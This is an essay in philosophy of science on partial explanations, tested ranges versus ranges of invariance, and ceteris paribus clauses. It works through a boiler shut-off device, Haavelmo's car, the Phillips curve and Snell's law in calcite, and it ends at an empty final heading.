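# Partial explanations that hold only within the tested range, and the role of ceteris paribus clauses

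## What a partial explanation claims and what testing it can show

A partial explanation names some of the parts or causes behind a system's behaviour and leaves the rest unstated or untested. Most explanations in science and engineering are partial. Philosophers of science ask what such an explanation commits its author to, while engineers must decide how far to trust it on cases that nobody has tried.

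Take a safety device that should shut off the gas to a boiler when the pressurised water inside gets hotter than 90 °C. Its diagram shows four parts in a row: a thermometer, a comparator that checks the reading against the limit, a relay and a valve. An engineer has tested the whole device in 3,000 simulated episodes of overheating, with peaks between 90 and 120 °C, and it shut off the gas every time. She has also removed the thermometer and the comparator and checked each on the bench, but she has never examined the relay or the valve on its own. What may she say about an episode that peaks at 140 °C?

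She can argue from the run of 3,000 successes, treated as a sample, or from the diagram and what she knows about the parts. The successes alone support a fairly strong claim about episodes like the ones she tried, but no claim about 140 °C.

### Parts, interventions and "post hoc"

The diagram is a modular model, which means that each part should keep working in the same way when somebody changes another part. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, treats this independence as the mark of a genuine component. An investigator who knows how one part's behaviour has changed can work out what the whole will do, because the rules for the other parts stay the same. With a thermometer that reads two degrees high, for instance, the device should shut off the gas at a true 88 °C. If changing one part automatically alters the rules for the others, then on this view the investigator has probably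 divided the system in the wrong places. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, doubts that a right division always exists, arguing that a single cause cannot always vary while the overall set of laws stays the same.

A modular model is partially validated when someone has checked only some of its parts, or only the whole, against the system. Checking only the whole can miss errors that cancel out. For example, if a thermometer reads two degrees high and feeds a comparator whose limit is also set two degrees high, the pair gives correct results until someone replaces the thermometer.

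Testing what a part does requires an intervention, which is a change that sets one variable directly and affects others only through that variable. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both storms and low readings, so the readings predict storms. To find out whether the reading causes the storm, an experimenter has to set the dial without changing the air pressure, for example by letting a random number generator choose "high" or "low" and nailing the dial in place. The correlation with storms should then vanish. Lowering the air pressure to lower the reading would not test this, because air pressure affects storms independently of the reading. On the boiler device, feeding the comparator a chosen voltage from a bench supply is an intervention on its input, but heating the whole cabinet is not,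 because the heat also reaches the relay and the valve.

A record of 3,000 episodes lists what happened, but an explanation commits its author to more. For Woodward, it must also show what would have happened if an intervention had made things different. If the engineer explains a shutdown by the high voltage that the thermometer sent to the comparator, she is committed to a claim about what would have happened at a low voltage, but not to any claim about the spring inside the valve. Leaving out the spring does no harm until some new input acts on it.

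People sometimes dismiss explanations of this kind as "post hoc", which has two meanings. In general scientific use, an explanation is post hoc if someone constructed it after observing the behaviour. In machine learning, the phrase usually means that someone produced the explanation after the model's training, the automatic process that adjusts its internal numbers to fit example data. An explanation can be post hoc in one sense but not the other. A mechanic who finds a split hose in an overheated car explains the overheating after observing it, but no trained model is involved. A researcher who studies a trained language model and predicts its response to a sentence nobody has yet typed in relies on an explanation produced after the training but before the behaviour.

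Neither label implies that the explanation is false. Whether the split hose caused the overheating doesn't depend on when someone diagnosed it, but the timing does affect the evidence. An account chosen because it fits twenty observations will fit them whether or not it is true, and the fit counts for less the more freely the author could adjust the account. New observations can provide the missing evidence. For example, a mechanic can replace the hose and see whether the engine stays cool. An explanation produced after a model is trained carries a different risk, because it is separate from the model and may misdescribe what the model computes. An investigator can test it by changing the part of the model that it names and seeing whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct.

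### The tested range and the range of invariance

The tested range is the set of inputs and background conditions under which somebody has compared the model with the system. The range of invariance is the set of interventions and changes of background under which a relation does in fact continue to hold, whether or not anyone has tested them. (Woodward calls it the "domain of invariance".)

A spring shows how the tested range can differ from the range of invariance. Its pull grows in proportion to its extension, but Woodward notes in his paper on mechanisms that the relation breaks down if the extension is large enough. Suppose a student stretches a spring by up to 5 cm and finds the proportion exact throughout. The tested range is 0 to 5 cm, for that spring in that room. The range of invariance might end at 6 cm or at 30 cm, and the student's figures would be the same in either case. She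 knows the tested range from her notebook, but anything she says about a 6 cm extension is an inference.

The notebook may not list every condition that limits the tested range. If all 3,000 boiler episodes took place in dry air, the tested range covers only dry air, even if nobody logged the humidity.

Nor does a long list of harmless background changes count for much. Woodward gives the example of the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999, all of them, let us suppose, dimes. That regularity would survive a change in the position of Mars or in the leadership of China. It would not survive an intervention on its own variables, because a penny placed in the pocket stays a penny. The relation between friction and the force pressing two surfaces together is different. It survives many changes in that force, and breaks down if someone greases the surface. So it has a range of invariance,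 with edges, while the regularity about the coins holds under no interventions at all. (Why some relations survive more changes than others is the subject of Haavelmo's example of the car, in the next section.)

### Four kinds of "other things being equal"

Researchers usually add "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, to acknowledge that an explanation has limits without saying where they are. Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, distinguishes several conditions the phrase can express.

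A comparative clause requires the unmentioned factors to stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives the example that, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident. This compares two situations that differ only in the alcohol and its effects.

An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, other things being equal, a car left on level ground stays where it is. Holding the disturbing factors constant would not be enough, since a steady push moves the car just as surely as a changing one.

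Exclusive clauses divide again by whether their author can list everything they exclude. A definite clause gives the list, as in "water boils at 100 °C, provided that it is pure and the pressure is one standard atmosphere." A claim with such a clause can be refuted. Pure water in a very smooth vessel can pass 100 °C without boiling, so the claim's author must lengthen the list or give up the claim. An indefinite clause has no complete list, as in "birds can fly, other things being equal." A bird may be a penguin, have a broken wing, or be covered in oil, and further exceptions are possible however long the list. Whether a claim with an indefinite clause still has any content is a long-running dispute, which the section on Snell's law discusses.

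Most comparative clauses contain an exclusive clause. Let y be the outcome, x the factor of interest and z everything else that x does not influence. An unrestricted comparative claim is that raising x raises y at every fixed value of z. This is true if y = x + z. If y = x × z, it is true only when z is positive, because raising x does nothing when z = 0 and lowers y when z is negative. The claim must then be restricted by adding "provided that z is positive". This condition is an exclusive clause because it rules out some values of z rather than holding z constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a restricted comparative law as a comparative law within the scope of an exclusive clause.

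If the driver's engine stays off on both the drunk evening and the sober one, everything except the alcohol is equal, yet the alcohol makes no difference to the risk of a crash. Schurz proved that the unrestricted version holds only where the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defines, but in moderately complex systems they usually do interact.

In a randomised experiment, the investigator splits a sample by chance, raises x in one half and compares the halves. Apart from random error, chance balances the other factors, including those nobody has thought of. This satisfies the comparative clause, "all others being equal", but does not ensure that the exclusive clause, "all others being right", is met. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a positive result strongly confirms the law only for the population that supplied the sample. *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris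 Rectis Laws* (Schurz, 2014) puts the contrast between the clauses in logical terms. The comparative clause covers every value of the remaining factors, while the exclusive clause asserts only that the relation holds at some values. Knowing that a law holds in the exclusive sense therefore tells us much less about a new case.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the engineer ignores the diagram and treats the device as a sealed box. Let q be the probability that it fails on an episode drawn in the same way as her tests. If the episodes are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Since 1 − q ≤ e^(−q), this q is at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If all n tests succeed, she can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for n = 3,000.

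Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how likely failures were to begin with.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations to use the 3/n rule. They recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. If a surgeon has had no deaths in 60 operations, the risk of death may, on that evidence, still be nearly 5%.

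The nuclear industry uses the same reasoning with a stricter standard. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support such a claim.

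The calculation assumes, among other things, that someone can recognise a failure and that the tests are independent. Bishop and Povyakalo think independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor protection system, because the software normally restarts from the same state after each shutdown. It is less obviously reasonable for other systems. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) build doubts about independence into the assessment and still obtain conservative bounds from failure-free tests.

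The most important assumption here is that the tests resemble later use. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) explains that software failures are deterministic, so the same sequence of inputs always produces the same failure. A failure rate is therefore the probability that use will hit a defective region of the inputs. This probability depends on both the device and its surroundings, so moving the device to another site can change it even if every part stays the same.

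If the change of surroundings is limited, a weaker bound still holds. Suppose no input is more than w times as likely at the new site as it was in the tests. Each failing input then contributes at most w times as much to the new failure rate as to the old one, so the new rate is at most w times the old and the bound becomes 3w/n. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test episodes, or 2%, peaked above 118 °C, and that every episode at the new site does, with peaks distributed within that band as they were in the tests. Then w = 50 and the bound is 5%. The engineer would get the same figure by using only those 60 tests and computing 3/60.

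Bishop and Povyakalo work through a similar case with five classes of demand and 3,000 tests, of which only six, or 0.2%, fell in the rarest class. If that class's share in use rises to 10.2%, w is 51 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. Running 300 more tests of the rare class lowers the bound to 0.22%. This remedy takes few extra tests, but it requires knowing in advance which class may become common. Without that knowledge, a w of 1,000 raises the bound from 3,000 tests to 100%.

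### Inputs that could not have occurred in the tests

The engineer's tests could not have included an episode that peaks at 140 °C, so no finite w applies. In the equations of Bishop and Povyakalo, a clean run places no constraint on failures in a class with no tests, and the device could fail on every member of that class. A device that always works up to 120 °C and never above it would have passed the same 3,000 tests, so even three million tests in that range could not show whether the device works at 140 °C.

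Any confidence about 140 °C has to come from knowledge of the parts. How much it helps to have checked half of them depends on how they connect. In their 2020 paper, Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what separate tests of the parts support about the whole, given a correct diagram and test inputs like those in use. If the failure of any part stops the device, the part with the fewest tests determines the bound on the probability of failure, and with fewer than three tests of that part the 95% bound is 100%. Bench tests of the thermometer and the comparator alone would therefore give no bound for the boiler device. With redundancy, testing only some of the parts can be enough. In one of their examples, a system works if either one part works or two others both work. It can fail only if the single part fails, so 3,000 failure-free tests of that part give the same 0.1% bound as 3,000 of the whole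 system, even if the other two parts are untested.

These bounds still cover only familiar inputs. To draw a conclusion about 140 °C, the engineer has to trace the new input through the diagram. Suppose her bench checks took the thermometer up to 200 °C and the comparator through every voltage the thermometer can produce. Both are then within their tested ranges at 140 °C. The comparator sends the relay the same "shut off" signal it sends at 110 °C, and the relay and valve have already responded to that signal 3,000 times. The device as a whole has not been tested at 140 °C, but along the routes in the diagram, no part receives an input outside its tested range.

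She can therefore predict that the device will shut off the gas at 140 °C, provided that the heat affects the relay and the valve only through the thermometer. If the valve sits on the hot pipe and its seal swells at 130 °C, the diagram omits a route by which heat affects the valve, and the prediction fails. Her proviso is a definite exclusive clause with a single condition, which she can test without overheating a boiler by warming the valve to 140 °C on the bench and sending it the signal.

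## Haavelmo's car and the difference between a regularity and a mechanism

The boiler engineer could say something about 140 °C because she had a diagram and had tested some of its parts. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described the position of someone who has only the test results. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he imagines speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests might give a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to reach any speed he wanted.

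Haavelmo would still not advise anyone who wanted to understand cars to spend time on such measurements. The relation does not explain the car's inner workings, and it may break down as soon as any working part changes. He says it has very little autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch for how well a relation survives changes in the rest of the system. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others.

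Haavelmo was writing for economists, who can seldom experiment. They observe an economy only under the conditions that happen to occur, and may never see the equivalent of the car reaching a hill.

### Two cars with the same test record

A model with two parts shows how much the speed tests leave open. Let θ be the throttle opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and let the engine push the car forward with a force of kθ newtons. Air resistance, or drag, pushes back with a force of cv², where v is the speed in metres per second. The car stops accelerating when the two forces balance, so kθ = cv² and the top speed is

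v = √(kθ/c).

This speed depends on k and c only through their ratio. Suppose the flat-road tests fit v = 40√θ exactly, which makes the ratio 1,600. A low-drag car with k = 1,600 and c = 1 and a high-drag car with k = 3,200 and c = 2 would both produce these results. Both reach 20 m/s at quarter throttle, and their speeds match at every other setting, so an investigator could not determine from any number of flat-road tests which of the two he is driving.

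The two cars reach different speeds on a hill. If the slope adds 300 N of resistance, the low-drag car at quarter throttle has 100 N left to overcome drag and reaches 10 m/s, while the high-drag car has 500 N left and reaches 15.8 m/s.

The investigator can also find out which car he has by testing the drag alone, without a hill. He brings the car up to 20 m/s on the flat, takes it out of gear and measures how quickly it slows down. Engineers call this a coast-down test. The figures below assume that the car has a mass of 1,000 kg and that only drag slows it.

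| | Low-drag car (k = 1,600, c = 1) | High-drag car (k = 3,200, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed on the flat, θ = 0.25 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Top speed on the hill, θ = 0.25 | 10 m/s | 15.8 m/s |
| Drag at 20 m/s | 400 N | 800 N |
| Time to coast from 20 to 10 m/s | 50 s | 25 s |

Economists call this difficulty the identification problem. As Heckman writes in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), many theoretical models, and therefore many causal interpretations, may be consistent with the same data. Haavelmo hoped economists could use something like the coast-down test. In *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), which he presented in 1954 but did not publish in his lifetime, he suggests that they may be able to explain a whole market economy by combining relations from simpler "partial" experiments, such as separate studies of supply and demand.

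### Coflux equations and the "routine of change"

Frisch had raised the problem in response to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who fitted equations to business-cycle statistics for the League of Nations. In *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938), Frisch called the work perhaps the most important recent advance in its field, but denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle. Tinbergen had more or less assumed that the relations he found by fitting curves were the same in kind as those in the theories.

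Frisch thought that equations fitted to economic data were often "coflux" equations. Suppose that two structural equations, each describing one part of an economy, hold at the same time. An observer sees only movements that satisfy both. Combining the two may give a single equation that determines today's value of one variable, x₁, from its own earlier value and from present and past values of another variable, x₂. This equation can fit the record perfectly, but it describes only what Frisch, in a passage quoted in Cartwright's *A Case Study in Realism* (1989), called the "routine of change" that x₁ and x₂ follow. It can be trusted as long as both variables keep moving as they did in the past, but it supports no conclusion about what happens to x₁ when the other terms are set to arbitrary values.

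Cartwright also points out that the coefficients of a coflux equation all depend on the same underlying parameters, so a policymaker who changes one coefficient may unknowingly change the others. Suppose a mechanic wants to raise the 40 in the car's flat-road equation, v = 40√θ, to 50. He can fit a stronger engine (k = 2,500, c = 1) or a sleeker body (k = 1,600, c = 0.64). At quarter throttle on the flat, either change takes the low-drag car from 20 to 25 m/s. On the hill, it reaches 18.0 m/s with the stronger engine but 12.5 m/s with the sleeker body, so knowing only that the coefficient is now 50 isn't enough to work out the car's speed there.

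Haavelmo calls any relation derived by combining others "confluent". A confluent relation never has more autonomy than the relations behind it and usually has less, because a change in any one of them can make it fail. If a new engine changes the law kθ, the drag law still holds, but the formula for top speed does not. To define degrees of autonomy, he imagines all the structures that might describe the economy in any conceivable situation and asks how large a part of this class satisfies the relation. He gives no method for measuring that size, and he doesn't think logic can separate the original relations from the confluent ones. Finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition, and he calls it an art. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, finds that both concepts later disappeared from the textbooks, apart from fragments.

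### Why a fragile relation can last for years

The relation v = 40√θ will hold for a car that never leaves the plain for as long as the car's parts last. Haavelmo therefore distinguishes a relation's autonomy, which concerns all the changes that might occur, from its observed persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur.

He drew a matching distinction between a factor's potential influence, which is the difference it would make if it varied, and its factual influence, which is the difference its variations made in a particular set of data. The slope of the road has a large potential influence on speed, but its factual influence in the flat-road tests is zero. An analyst looking for the simplest equation that fits those tests would leave the slope out. Haavelmo thought economists often made a similar choice when their data looked simpler than their theories, discarding elements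 that would have explained why a fitted equation later broke down.

Hoover and Juselius (2012), in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, add that a constant factor causes no problems for simulating behaviour while it stays constant, but it does cause problems for recovering the causal structure from the data or using the model to predict what happens when that factor changes.

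An economist can use much the same reasoning to judge when "other things being equal" is a useful assumption. It is more useful when the unmentioned factors have little potential influence or seldom change. Haavelmo also describes a case in which a great many powerful factors each usually stay constant but occasionally make a large jump. With so many factors, at least one is jumping almost all the time. An economist can still state a law for the case in which they all stay constant, but that case does not approximate the world he observes.

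### The part that nobody tested

Suppose the coast-down test shows that c = 1. The flat-road record then gives k = 1,600. The investigator has measured the drag by itself, but he knows the engine only from the behaviour of the whole car, and he has never opened the throttle more than halfway.

At half throttle the model gives 28.3 m/s, which is what he observed. At full throttle it predicts 40 m/s. But this engine's force stays at 800 N above half throttle, perhaps because its fuel pump has reached its limit, so the car still reaches only 28.3 m/s. More coast-down tests would not have revealed the problem, even if he had started them at 40 m/s, because the engine does not drive the car during those tests.

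The prediction for the hill also depends on the engine. On the flat, each throttle opening gave a single top speed, so the tests never showed the engine's force at quarter throttle and 10 m/s. The model assumes that this force is 400 N, as it was at 20 m/s. An engine that delivers a fixed power at each throttle opening would push harder as the car slowed. With the right power at each opening, it would match all the flat-road and coast-down results, but the car would climb the hill at about 15.1 m/s. The coast-down test decides between the two cars in the table but doesn't rule out other engines.

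The investigator can now predict the effects of some changes that were never in his data. Suppose he replaces the engine with one that, according to bench tests, pushes with 625 N at any speed. The top speed on the flat should then be 25 m/s. He could not have predicted this from the old throttle readings alone, since they also fit the high-drag car, which would reach only 17.7 m/s with the same engine. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used "autonomous" in a sense that suits this case. According to the discussion in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, he applied the word to a relation that a modeller can take out of one model and insert in another.

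So the explanation adds to a summary of the data only for changes that the tested part governs. For the old engine at full throttle, the model is a curve extended past its last observation, and writing the curve as a balance of two forces doesn't make the extension more reliable.

### Woodward on shallow and deep explanations

The throttle relation is still better than the link between a barometer and a storm, because pressing the pedal does make the car go faster. Woodward therefore grants that a driver can explain the car's speed by the position of the pedal, within the relation's range of invariance. On his account, a generalisation explains if it would still hold under at least some interventions on its own variables, whether or not it counts as a law.

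Above that threshold, explanations differ in depth. A hill, a headwind, a different fuel mixture, clean spark plugs or pressing the pedal hard enough to break it would disrupt the throttle relation. Woodward agrees with Haavelmo that an explanation resting on this relation alone is shallow. The engineering principles behind it hold under nearly every change that leaves the throttle relation intact, and under many that disrupt it, so we can use them to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

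This comparison works when one range of invariance contains the other. The ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation are another such pair. Both relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but van der Waals's equation also allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, so it holds in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails. When neither range contains the other, as is often the case, Woodward appeals to the changes that matter most in a given science. Scientists learn from experience which changes these are. Physicists, for instance, expect a fundamental law to hold at any place and any time.

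On this view, the difference between a regularity and a mechanism is partly one of degree. That seems right for the car, but it creates a practical problem for the investigator, because an explanation's depth comes from its range of invariance and tests reveal only part of that range.

### Can the parts be changed one at a time?

The prediction for the new engine depended on the assumption that fitting it would not change the drag. Daniel Hausman and Woodward treat this independence of parts, or modularity, as a general condition on causal systems.

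Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, use modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many methods for inferring causes from statistics. It states that once the direct causes of a variable are fixed, the variable carries no further information about anything except its own effects. For example, once the air pressure is known, a barometer reading gives no extra information about storms. They argue that the principle is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and that anyone who gives up the principle must also give up that idea of causation.

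Cartwright doubts that causes can always vary separately, and replies that causal systems need not be so convenient for the people who study them. Her later commentary, *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009), rejects both of Hausman and Woodward's theses and the connection between them.

To illustrate the worry, suppose the same duct feeds air to the engine and disturbs the airflow around the body. Widening it raises k from 1,600 to 1,920 and c from 1 to 1.2. The ratio is still 1,600, so every flat-road speed stays the same and widening the duct seems to make no difference. On the hill, however, the speed at quarter throttle rises from 10 to 12.2 m/s. Someone who thought the duct affected only the engine would have predicted 13.4 m/s.

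Systems that compensate for damage raise a related difficulty. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* discusses Sandra Mitchell's argument that such systems are not modular, because their causal relations can't be disrupted independently. Cruise control is a mild example. If a mechanic bolts a box to the roof, the control opens the throttle to offset the added drag, and the speed stays the same. An experimenter who watched only the speed might conclude that drag has no effect on it.

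Hausman and Woodward's reply, *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), accepts that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument. It reconstructs the argument and questions her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when causes work by chance. Woodward's account of explanation suggests a further answer to the duct example, because the interventions it concerns need not be possible in practice. Widening the duct is a poor intervention on the engine, but a better fuel might raise k without changing c. The objection is much stronger where no such alternative exists even in principle.

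Steel (2006) raises a different objection in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, arguing that Hausman and Woodward's reasoning is invalid as it stands and that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. Reformulating modularity would make the argument valid, but he doubts that it would then offer much new insight. His criticism concerns what follows from modularity, so a system could be modular even if he is right.

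The investigator with the car doesn't need to settle whether causal systems in general are modular. He needs to know whether this change of engine alters this car's drag, and he can find out by repeating the coast-down test afterwards. (Climate modellers often have no such test, as a later section describes.)

### Capacities and models without structure

Cartwright's doubts about modularity don't lead her to give up on separate causes. In *A Case Study in Realism* she argues that econometricians are committed to "capacities", by which she means causal powers that a feature carries with it from one situation to another. Her example is the equation for demand,

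q = ap + u,

where q is the quantity that people buy, p is the price and u is a random disturbance. The Cowles Commission, a research group that developed Haavelmo's ideas in Chicago, wanted to estimate a from data produced under one arrangement of the economy. It then wanted to use the same a to predict what would happen under another. This makes sense only if a measures something about price that stays the same when other parts of the economy change. The drag on the car has a capacity in this sense. At 20 m/s it contributes 400 N of resistance whether the car is speeding up, slowing down or climbing.

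The British econometrician David Hendry, with Robert Engle and Jean-François Richard, looks for stable relations that policymakers can rely on when they manipulate a variable, even if other factors change too. The parameters of their models describe the process as a whole and don't divide its behaviour among separate causes. A driver who took this approach could ignore the engine and measure how speed responds to the throttle on many roads, in many winds and with many loads, keeping whatever relation held throughout.

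Cartwright calls Hendry's approach a "new instrumentalism", because it treats science as a tool for control and does without theory. She concedes that he is a realist in one respect, since he thinks stable relations reflect objective processes. She objects that scientists since Galileo have studied features in isolation and applied the results elsewhere, and that we have no method for studying nature as a whole.

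That describes the coast-down test well, but it is an argument about our methods, and nature may not work the way they assume. Cartwright herself writes that we had better hope it does. Hendry's driver has better-supported predictions for the roads and loads he has tried than the investigator with the two-part model, who may be wrong about the engine. But the driver cannot predict how the car would run with an engine that nobody has yet fitted.

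### The Phillips curve

The best-known economic case of a relation that failed when policy changed began with a long run of good data. In 1958 A. W. Phillips, an economist from New Zealand working in London, compared unemployment in Britain with the yearly change in money wages from 1861 to 1957. He fitted a curve to the years up to 1913,

y + 0.9 = 9.638 x^(−1.394),

where x is the percentage of workers unemployed and y is the percentage rise in wages. Many later observations lay close to it. At 5.5% unemployment the curve gives steady wages. At 2.5% it gives a rise of 1.8% a year, which growth in productivity of about 2% would cover, so prices need not rise. Phillips also attached a definite exclusive clause to the relation, which set aside years in or just after a very rapid rise in import prices.

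Many economists took such curves to mean that a government could choose slightly lower unemployment by accepting slightly higher inflation. The relation broke down in the 1970s. In 1970, with roughly 2.5% of workers unemployed, British wages rose by around 10%. In 1975 unemployment was around 4%, for which the curve gives a wage rise of half a per cent, but wages rose by more than 20%. The clause about import prices might cover 1975, after the jump in the price of oil, but it is harder to apply to 1970.

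Robert Lucas explained the general problem in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. The coefficients of a fitted equation depend partly on people's expectations, which depend on policy. A new policy can therefore change the coefficients the government uses to predict that policy's effects. Hoover and Juselius point out that Jacob Marschak had addressed the problem directly in 1953.

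A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that wages rise each year by the amount on the curve plus the inflation workers expect. Before 1914 Britain was on the gold standard and prices had no lasting upward trend, so expected inflation may have stayed near zero. Like the slope of the road in the speed tests, expected inflation could have had a large potential influence but hardly any factual influence. If a government then holds unemployment at 2%, the curve gives wage rises of 2.8%, and with productivity growing by 2%, prices rise by 0.8%. If workers always expect the previous year's inflation to continue, wages rise by 3.6% in the second year and prices by 1.6%. Inflation keeps rising by 0.8 points a year and reaches about 8% in the tenth.

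An economist could repair the equation in this example by adding expected inflation, much as an engineer could add the slope to the car's equation. But Lucas's objection would still apply, because workers who notice that inflation climbs every year will stop using last year's figure as their forecast. The policy then changes one of the repaired model's rules as well as its inputs, which is a failure of modularity. Haavelmo had allowed for something similar in 1944, when he observed that a consumer may have a definite plan for responding to a price change but see things differently after carrying it out.

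Phillips curves with a term for expectations remained in use, sometimes as measuring instruments. Hoover and Juselius cite the US Congressional Budget Office, which in 1995 published estimates of the "natural" rate of unemployment derived from one version of the curve. Deriving those estimates required assuming that the curve holds, so they can't count as evidence for it.

Other economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. In 1999 Heckman judged the record of this approach "at best, mixed". He thought that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and that economists had yet to carry out the programme of estimating parameters that hold across actual changes in policy. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested whether several models of the American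 economy remained stable when monetary policy changed. Some of the models in which people look ahead, as Lucas's argument recommends, were less stable than older backward-looking models that also fitted the data better. Deriving a parameter from preferences gives economists a reason to hope that it will survive a change of policy, but they still have to test whether it does.

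## Snell's law and the content of "other things being equal"

Phillips exempted years of fast-rising import prices from his curve, and that exemption may cover its failure in 1975. An economist who wanted to keep the curve could have exempted 1970 too, for some other reason, and then the next year that didn't fit. If exceptions can be added this freely, the clause protects a worthless relation as well as a good one. Philosophers disagree about whether "other things being equal" can avoid this problem when nobody can list what it excludes, and one of their standard examples comes from optics.

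Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one transparent material into another. If a ray meets the surface at an angle θ₁ from the perpendicular and continues at θ₂, then

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂,

where n, the refractive index of a material, is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that material. The index of air is about 1 and that of ordinary glass about 1.5. A ray that enters glass at 30° therefore has sin θ₂ = 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 and continues at 19.5°. A ray that meets the glass head-on, at 0°, goes straight through.

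Calcite, a clear mineral, breaks along flat cleavage faces. Light that meets one of these faces head-on splits into two rays. One goes straight through, and the other bends 6.2° away from the perpendicular. After 1 cm of crystal the rays are 1.1 mm apart, which is why a dot under a piece of calcite looks double. Snell's law can't account for the bent ray with any refractive index n₂, because sin 0° = 0 and the law therefore always gives θ₂ = 0.

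The second ray bends because calcite is anisotropic, which means that its optical properties depend on direction. (Glass, water and air are normally isotropic, or the same in every direction.) The refractive index is 1.658 for light whose electric field vibrates across the crystal's axis of symmetry and 1.486 for light whose field vibrates along it. The perpendicular to a cleavage face makes an angle of 44.6° with the axis. In the theory of such crystals, the second ray travels at an angle φ from the axis, where

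tan φ = (1.658/1.486)² × tan 44.6°.

This gives φ = 50.8°, which is 6.2° away from the perpendicular. The first ray obeys Snell's law at every angle, with an index of 1.658.

### Cartwright's argument about false laws

In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* (reprinted in 1983), Cartwright quotes Snell's law from page 21 of a textbook by Miles Klein, who states it there without restriction. Klein doesn't limit the law to isotropic media until some 500 pages later, when he derives it from electromagnetic theory.

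Read literally, then, the law on page 21 is false, and physicists know it. With "other things being equal" in front, it may be true, but it covers only the few cases where conditions are right, since, as Cartwright points out, most media are anisotropic. Yet scientists also use laws of this kind to explain what happens in the other cases. Cartwright was arguing against the view that explaining an event means deriving it from true laws and the circumstances. On that view, a false law explains nothing, and a true law about isotropic media can't explain what happens in calcite, which is anisotropic.

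Snell's law is a mild case because physicists can state the missing condition. Cartwright does so in her "Refined Snell's Law", which applies to any two isotropic media. *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, a 2002 paper by Earman, Roberts and Smith, calls ceteris paribus clauses of this kind "lazy", since people leave the condition out only to save effort.

Even the refined law needs another condition. For a ray in glass that meets air at 50°, it gives sin θ₂ = 1.5 × 0.766 = 1.15, but no angle has a sine above 1. All the light reflects back into the glass. Cartwright's wording implies a refracted ray at every boundary between isotropic media, so it too is false without the condition that a ray leaving glass for air must arrive at less than 41.8°. Physicists can keep correcting the list of conditions because they can use electromagnetic theory to work out what belongs on it. Biologists and economists usually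 have no such theory from which to derive the conditions in their clauses.

### False or empty

A worse problem is that, without a complete list, the claim can become trivially true. Suppose a biologist claims that all birds can fly. Penguins are a counterexample. If she retreats to "all birds can fly unless something interferes", and by interference she means anything that stops a bird from flying, she has claimed only that birds can fly except for those that can't, which would be just as true of tortoises.

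The philosopher Marc Lange set out this dilemma in 1993. A law with exceptions is false if stated without a ceteris paribus clause, but with an open-ended clause it seems to hold whatever happens. Reutlinger and Unterhuber (2014), in *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws*, distinguish this dilemma from Cartwright's worry that a hedged law applies to too few cases. On Lange's second alternative, the law is true by definition and so gives no information about any case.

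Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel, whose 1988 paper on "provisos" was about applying theories. Hempel argued that before scientists can derive a prediction, they must assume that only the factors they have taken into account make a difference in the case at hand. An earlier example from Canfield and Lehrer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, shows why nobody can list everything this assumption rules out. A thread breaks when its load exceeds its strength, unless a magnet holds up the weight. We can exclude magnets, but then we must exclude the next thing that might hold up the weight, and so on without end.

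### Promises to explain the exceptions

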